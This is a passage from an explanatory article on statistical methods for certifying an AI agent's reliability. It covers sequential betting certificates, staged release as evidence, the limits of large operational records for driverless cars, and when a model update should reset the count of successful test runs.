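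A new request usually costs more than an extra run because someone has to find it and work out the right order. If preparing a request costs c times as much as a run, the most efficient number of runs per request is √(c(1 − r)/r), which is three when c = 9 and r = 0.5. The original design of 60 requests with ten runs each costs as much as 1,140 runs and is worth about 109 independent demands. For the same money, the company could run 95 requests three times each, which is worth about 142.

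Adding more tasks also has limits. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines whether a ranking of models or agents would stay the same with new tasks, new supporting software or new benchmarks. It uses generalizability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in scores among such conditions. An evaluator can use a first set of results to predict how precise a larger study would be. The same reasoning applies to a single agent. Suppose the purchasing agent's success rate varies from week to week with a standard deviation of three percentage points, because supplier websites change. If the company runs every test in one week, its standard error for long-run reliability can't fall below three points, even with thousands of requests. Spreading the tests over four weeks lowers that minimum to 1.5 points.

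### Certificates for teams that keep looking

The calculations so far assume that the company fixes the length of the test in advance. In practice, a team may watch the results as they come in and release the agent when they look good. Suppose the team wants to show a failure probability below 5%, which takes 59 clean runs in a row, and restarts the count after every failure. An agent that fails on exactly 5% of requests would pass after about 390 runs on average. With no limit on the number of runs, even an agent that fails half the time would eventually pass.

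Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose experiment on shared models appeared earlier, also give a certificate that stays valid however often the team looks. It works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the agent is no better than a stated reliability p_0. The team starts with one unit of imaginary money. After each run, it multiplies its money by

1 + λ(y − p_0)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet, which the team sets before seeing the result. If the agent really is no better than p_0, the bets don't make money on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then says that the money ever reaches 20 units with a probability of at most 5%. The team can therefore check after every run and issue the certificate as soon as it has 20 units.

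For a reliability of more than 95%, p_0 is 0.95. If the team expects the agent to succeed 99% of the time, the best bet is λ = (0.99 − 0.95)/(0.95 × 0.05), or 0.84. Each success then multiplies the money by 1.042, and each failure divides it by five. An agent that never fails earns the certificate after 73 runs, compared with 59 in the fixed test, and each failure requires about 39 more successes. The fixed test corresponds to the largest possible bet, λ = 1/0.95, which increases the money faster but loses all of it at the first failure.

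A poorly chosen bet delays the certificate but does not make it invalid. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the average number of tasks needed for a certificate ranged from 15 with a good bet to 404 with a very cautious one. A team that doesn't know how reliable its agent is can divide its starting money among several bet sizes.

The method tests the hypothesis that, whatever the past outcomes, the next run's chance of success is at most p_0. The runs need not be independent, but an average success rate of at most p_0 is not enough to satisfy this condition. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a single coin toss that decides every outcome. Each run, taken alone, has a 50% chance of success, but after one success all the others are certain to succeed. With p_0 = 0.5 and λ = 1, eight successes turn one unit into 25.6, so the certificate appears half the time instead of at most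 5%.

The purchasing agent's tests would have the same fault if the company repeated one easy request. The fault would be milder if the agent had good and bad weeks, because a run of successes would then suggest a good week and raise the chance of the next success above the long-run average. The company can remove the first problem by drawing each request at random from real use and starting a fresh session each time, and can reduce the second by testing over a longer period.

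A certificate also stays in force once the team has earned it. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that their software keeps it in force through 340 consecutive failures. This behavior is correct because the guarantee covers the probability of ever issuing a false certificate, but it means the company needs a separate alarm to detect when the agent has become worse.

### Staged release as a source of evidence

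Real use produces demands that a test team can't easily write, so a company can release an agent in stages and use each stage as evidence for the next. OpenAI described such a process in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The process requires a review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. Such a review adds statistical evidence only if someone has counted the uses and checked the outcomes in the previous stage.

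Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why each step should be fairly small. If all we know about an agent is that it has completed n demands without a failure, it has about an even chance of completing n more without one, but only about a 1 in 11 chance of completing 10n more. If the company moves from 300 clean requests under review to 3,000 without review, it should expect at least one failure. That may be acceptable if staff can cancel a wrong order within a day, and the company could restrict the first stage of release to orders that can be cancelled in that time.

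Requests count as evidence only if somebody checks them. Once the company stops reviewing every order, it might check a random 10% of its 25 daily requests. Collecting the 299 clean results needed for a 1% claim would then take about 120 working days instead of 12.

A very long record can contain little evidence about one kind of demand. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has covered 300 million miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and several of the cars then drive into a closed stretch of freeway without hitting anything. The crash record is still correct, because it counts only injury crashes. The evidence about freeway closures depends on how many the cars had met before, which could be few even in 300 million miles. If they had met 100 and handled every one correctly, that would have shown only that they mishandle fewer than about 3% of closures.

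Even large totals also provide limited evidence about rare events. If the cars had driven all 300 million miles without a particular kind of crash, the 3/n rule would put the rate of that crash below one in 100 million miles, assuming that software updates had not changed the risk.

Because the amount of evidence differs between kinds of demand, it makes sense to restrict and restore permissions separately for each kind. For example, the fleet's operator could suspend freeway driving and keep the cars on city streets. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles, letting an assessor combine road miles with evidence from design and verification.

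### When an update should restart the count

If the agent fails during a test, the developers will probably fix the cause. It is then more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix made no difference than to discard the earlier runs and start again from zero. Salako and Muhammad describe this 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright.

In the example with the uniform prior, the system needs 4,602 clean demands if it never fails and 9,229 in total if it fails once. Suppose it fails on demand 1,000. A team that restarts needs 4,602 more demands, while a team that keeps the record needs 8,229 more. Even if the failure comes on the last planned demand, keeping the record requires 4,627 more. Keeping the record therefore always requires at least as long a test of the repaired version as restarting does.

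That protection is absent when developers change an agent that has not failed. Suppose they replace the language model after 4,000 clean demands. If they kept the record, they would test the new model on only 602 demands, and most of the evidence would concern the old one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad change can increase the failure rate. After a change that could affect any request, such as a new model or a rewritten prompt, the count of successes should go back to zero. A correction to one form field is different, as explained in the section on reliability growth, and the company can reasonably keep the results for requests that don't use the field.

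Between these cases, the company can give the old record partial weight. If it is 90% sure that an updated agent still fails on at most 0.1% of requests, 83 clean runs restore 95% confidence in the 1% claim. At 125 requests a week, a team that updates its agent every Monday could finish those runs by Thursday. The 299 runs needed without the old record would take more than two weeks, and the agent would change again before they were done. The company has to base the 90% on evidence about similar updates, such as how often past ones raised the failure rate. Without that evidence, it can update less often or claim only what one week of clean requests supports, a failure probability below about 2.4%.
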